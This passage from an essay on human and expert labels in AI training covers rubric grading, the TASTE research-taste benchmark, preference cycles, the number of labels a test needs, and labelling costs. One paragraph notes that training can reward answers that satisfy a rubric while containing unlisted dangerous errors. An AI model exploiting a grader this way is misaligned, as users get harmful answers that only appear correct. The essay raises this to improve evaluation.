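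A developer who wants to keep that evidence can train a reward model to predict each person's choices from information about the person and the group. *Beyond Consensus* notes that individual and group differences require different ways of pooling data. For example, if someone has supplied only three labels, the model could also use labels from others in the group until that person has supplied enough to show how they differ. Pretraining may provide a good first guess about the group, but judgments from its members are needed to check whether that guess is a stereotype.

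### Grading with an expert's checklist

Ordinary raters cannot always judge specialised work, and a convincing wrong answer may fool them. One solution is to have experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. HealthBench (2025), a test of models' medical answers, uses rubrics written by a panel of physicians.

A rubric can be fairly simple. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever, and a doctor writes these criteria:

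| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | 5 |
| Asks how old the child is | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 |

A judging model checks the answer against each criterion, and a program adds up the points and divides by 10, the highest possible total. An answer that explains the urgent symptoms in plain language but does not ask the child's age scores 0.7. An answer that does everything else right but recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, scores 0.2. Developers can report the average score as a test result or use each answer's score as its reward in reinforcement learning.

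A doctor can write one set of criteria, which a judging model can apply to thousands of answers. A stronger judging model should apply them more accurately and could help draft them. But training will favour any answer that satisfies the criteria, including one with a dangerous mistake that nobody thought to list. Experts therefore have to keep reading the answers and revising the criteria as the model being trained changes.

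### Choosing between research proposals

Some work is so open-ended that even experts rarely agree about its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can predict experienced researchers' judgments of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

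Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues used only revised judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence, and it rose further when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts agree with its labels 77% of the time.

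The discussions also showed why the experts disagreed:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
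| Other reasons | 19% |

A model with broad knowledge of the literature could help catch misreadings and forgotten papers. Disagreements about what to expect from a technique are harder to resolve, because often only doing the research can show who is right. How much novelty matters compared with importance is partly a question of values, which can't be settled by experiment.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching 60% of the labels. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have scored that high roughly 40% of the time. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability. But Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about how the models compare.

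The results are evidence against the idea that stronger models need fewer human judgments of every kind. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of agents. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

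Part of the gap may still come from how the researchers asked for judgments. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but that result comes from only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

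Models do much better when an experiment can test the judgment. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment about experiments with measurable results, the best model beat the human expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

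*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications in place of labels made for the test. Six models read the research available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same fields in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. A match with later papers might only show that a model can follow research trends, so the researchers also asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models had not simply found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

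Expert labels seem hardest to replace when the outcome cannot be measured in time to guide training. A developer can use the result of a week-long experiment as a reward, but cannot wait ten years to find out whether a research programme was worth starting.

### Deciding what is wanted

People also have to decide what a model should aim for, because even understanding every possible aim perfectly would not show which one its developers want, as with the poems about the sun. Written principles leave similar choices open. For example, if a model must be both honest and encouraging, someone has to decide what it should tell a person who has put their savings into a bad business plan.

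A stronger model can greatly reduce the work these decisions take. It can apply two reasonable readings of a principle to thousands of requests and show people only the cases where the readings lead to different answers. If this reveals 20 independent yes-or-no questions, people can choose among about a million versions of the policy by making 20 decisions, whereas early projects used hundreds of thousands of preference labels. But each decision affects every later answer to that kind of request, so it makes sense to spend hours on each one, because a careless decision causes a systematic error.

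A capable model might predict most of these decisions correctly, but the developer would still need people to make some of them to measure how often the model is right. Predicting a committee's votes perfectly would still not determine who should be on it.

Sometimes the preferences themselves contain no answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible rules in these orders:

- The first group ranks A above B and B above C.
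- The second ranks B above C and C above A.
- The third ranks C above A and A above B.

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives A, B and C the same score, even though a clear majority prefers one option in each pair. More labels would only confirm the cycle. Someone has to choose how to settle it, such as by voting in a particular order or accepting a compromise that nobody ranked first.

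The same applies when AI systems do research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that developers can delegate safety problems with a clear numerical score to AI, even to models they do not fully trust, because anyone can check the result. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why. Some questions are also hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Automating the measurable work could leave people more time for these questions.

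### How many trusted labels does a test need?

Even a developer who trains a model without human labels needs some to find out whether it worked. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer about 75% of the time, and the developer wants to measure this to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a random sample of n independent pairs, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the accuracy. Setting the margin to 0.03 and solving for n gives

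n = 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 800

The formula doesn't depend on what the model learned in pretraining. A stronger model may need fewer training labels to reach 75%, but measuring that 75% still takes 800 labels. The developer can't use the model's own judgments to fill in missing labels, because the test is meant to check whether those judgments are right.

A model with 95% accuracy needs only about 200 labels for the same margin. But a 3-point margin is then much less useful, since it means that the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. If the developer instead wants to know the error rate to within a fifth of its value, the number of labels rises quickly as the model improves:

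| Accuracy | Error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | About 290 |
| 95% | 5% | About 1,800 |
| 99% | 1% | About 9,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | About 96,000 |

Rare but serious failures take the most human checks to rule out. If people check n randomly chosen answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no failures, and showing that it does so less than once in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000. Developers can find individual failures much faster by using difficult prompts, but this does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

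These figures apply to one population of prompts. A developer who wants an accuracy figure for each of ten languages needs 800 labels in each, or 8,000 in total. An accurate AI rater can reduce the number of labels people must provide, as Angelopoulos and colleagues showed, but people still have to check enough of its ratings to correct its mistakes.

Test labels also have to be better than ordinary training labels, because their errors do not average out. On the TASTE benchmark, 77% agreement would imply an error rate of about 13% if the labels and the other researchers were wrong equally often and independently. A perfect judge would then score only 87%. Collecting more pairs of the same quality would measure that limit more precisely but would not raise it. As models approach this limit, a test can no longer show whether they are improving.

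High scores on other tests are a poor substitute for checking the actual work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Baig and colleagues likewise expect that measuring models' ability in safety research will still need human data.

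### What developers pay experts for

News reports suggest that demand has moved towards judgments that require training or professional experience. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a worker in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents per labelling task. It also reports that a subsidiary of Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, was offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology, Malay, and computer coding in Spanish. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported rates of $150 an hour or more for workers including programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists.

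The training-data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours' pay at $50 an hour and less than one hour's at $150. At that rate, Mercor would pay about $1.5 billion a year. For comparison, Dawn cites an estimate of $3.8 billion for the whole data-labelling market in 2024.

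The TASTE experiment shows why expert labels can cost so much. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring proposals and another hour discussing them. With four researchers on each of the 45 questions, they spent a total of 90 hours to produce 92 usable pairs. At $150 an hour, each pair would cost almost $150, more than 100 times the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for an ordinary human-labelled pair. Collecting 800 pairs at the same rate would cost about $117,000.

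This spending is good evidence that developers expect human expertise to improve their models enough to justify the cost, and that pretraining hasn't made human data unnecessary. But it doesn't show how many judgments a model needs. Hourly rates depend on what a lawyer or banker could earn elsewhere, and a company competing to release the best model may pay for a small improvement or to save a few weeks.

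Besides preference labels, the money pays experts to write problems, rubrics and model answers, and to help build tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialised data companies to make the benchmark described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The number of preference labels used for each model could therefore be falling while total spending on human expertise rises.
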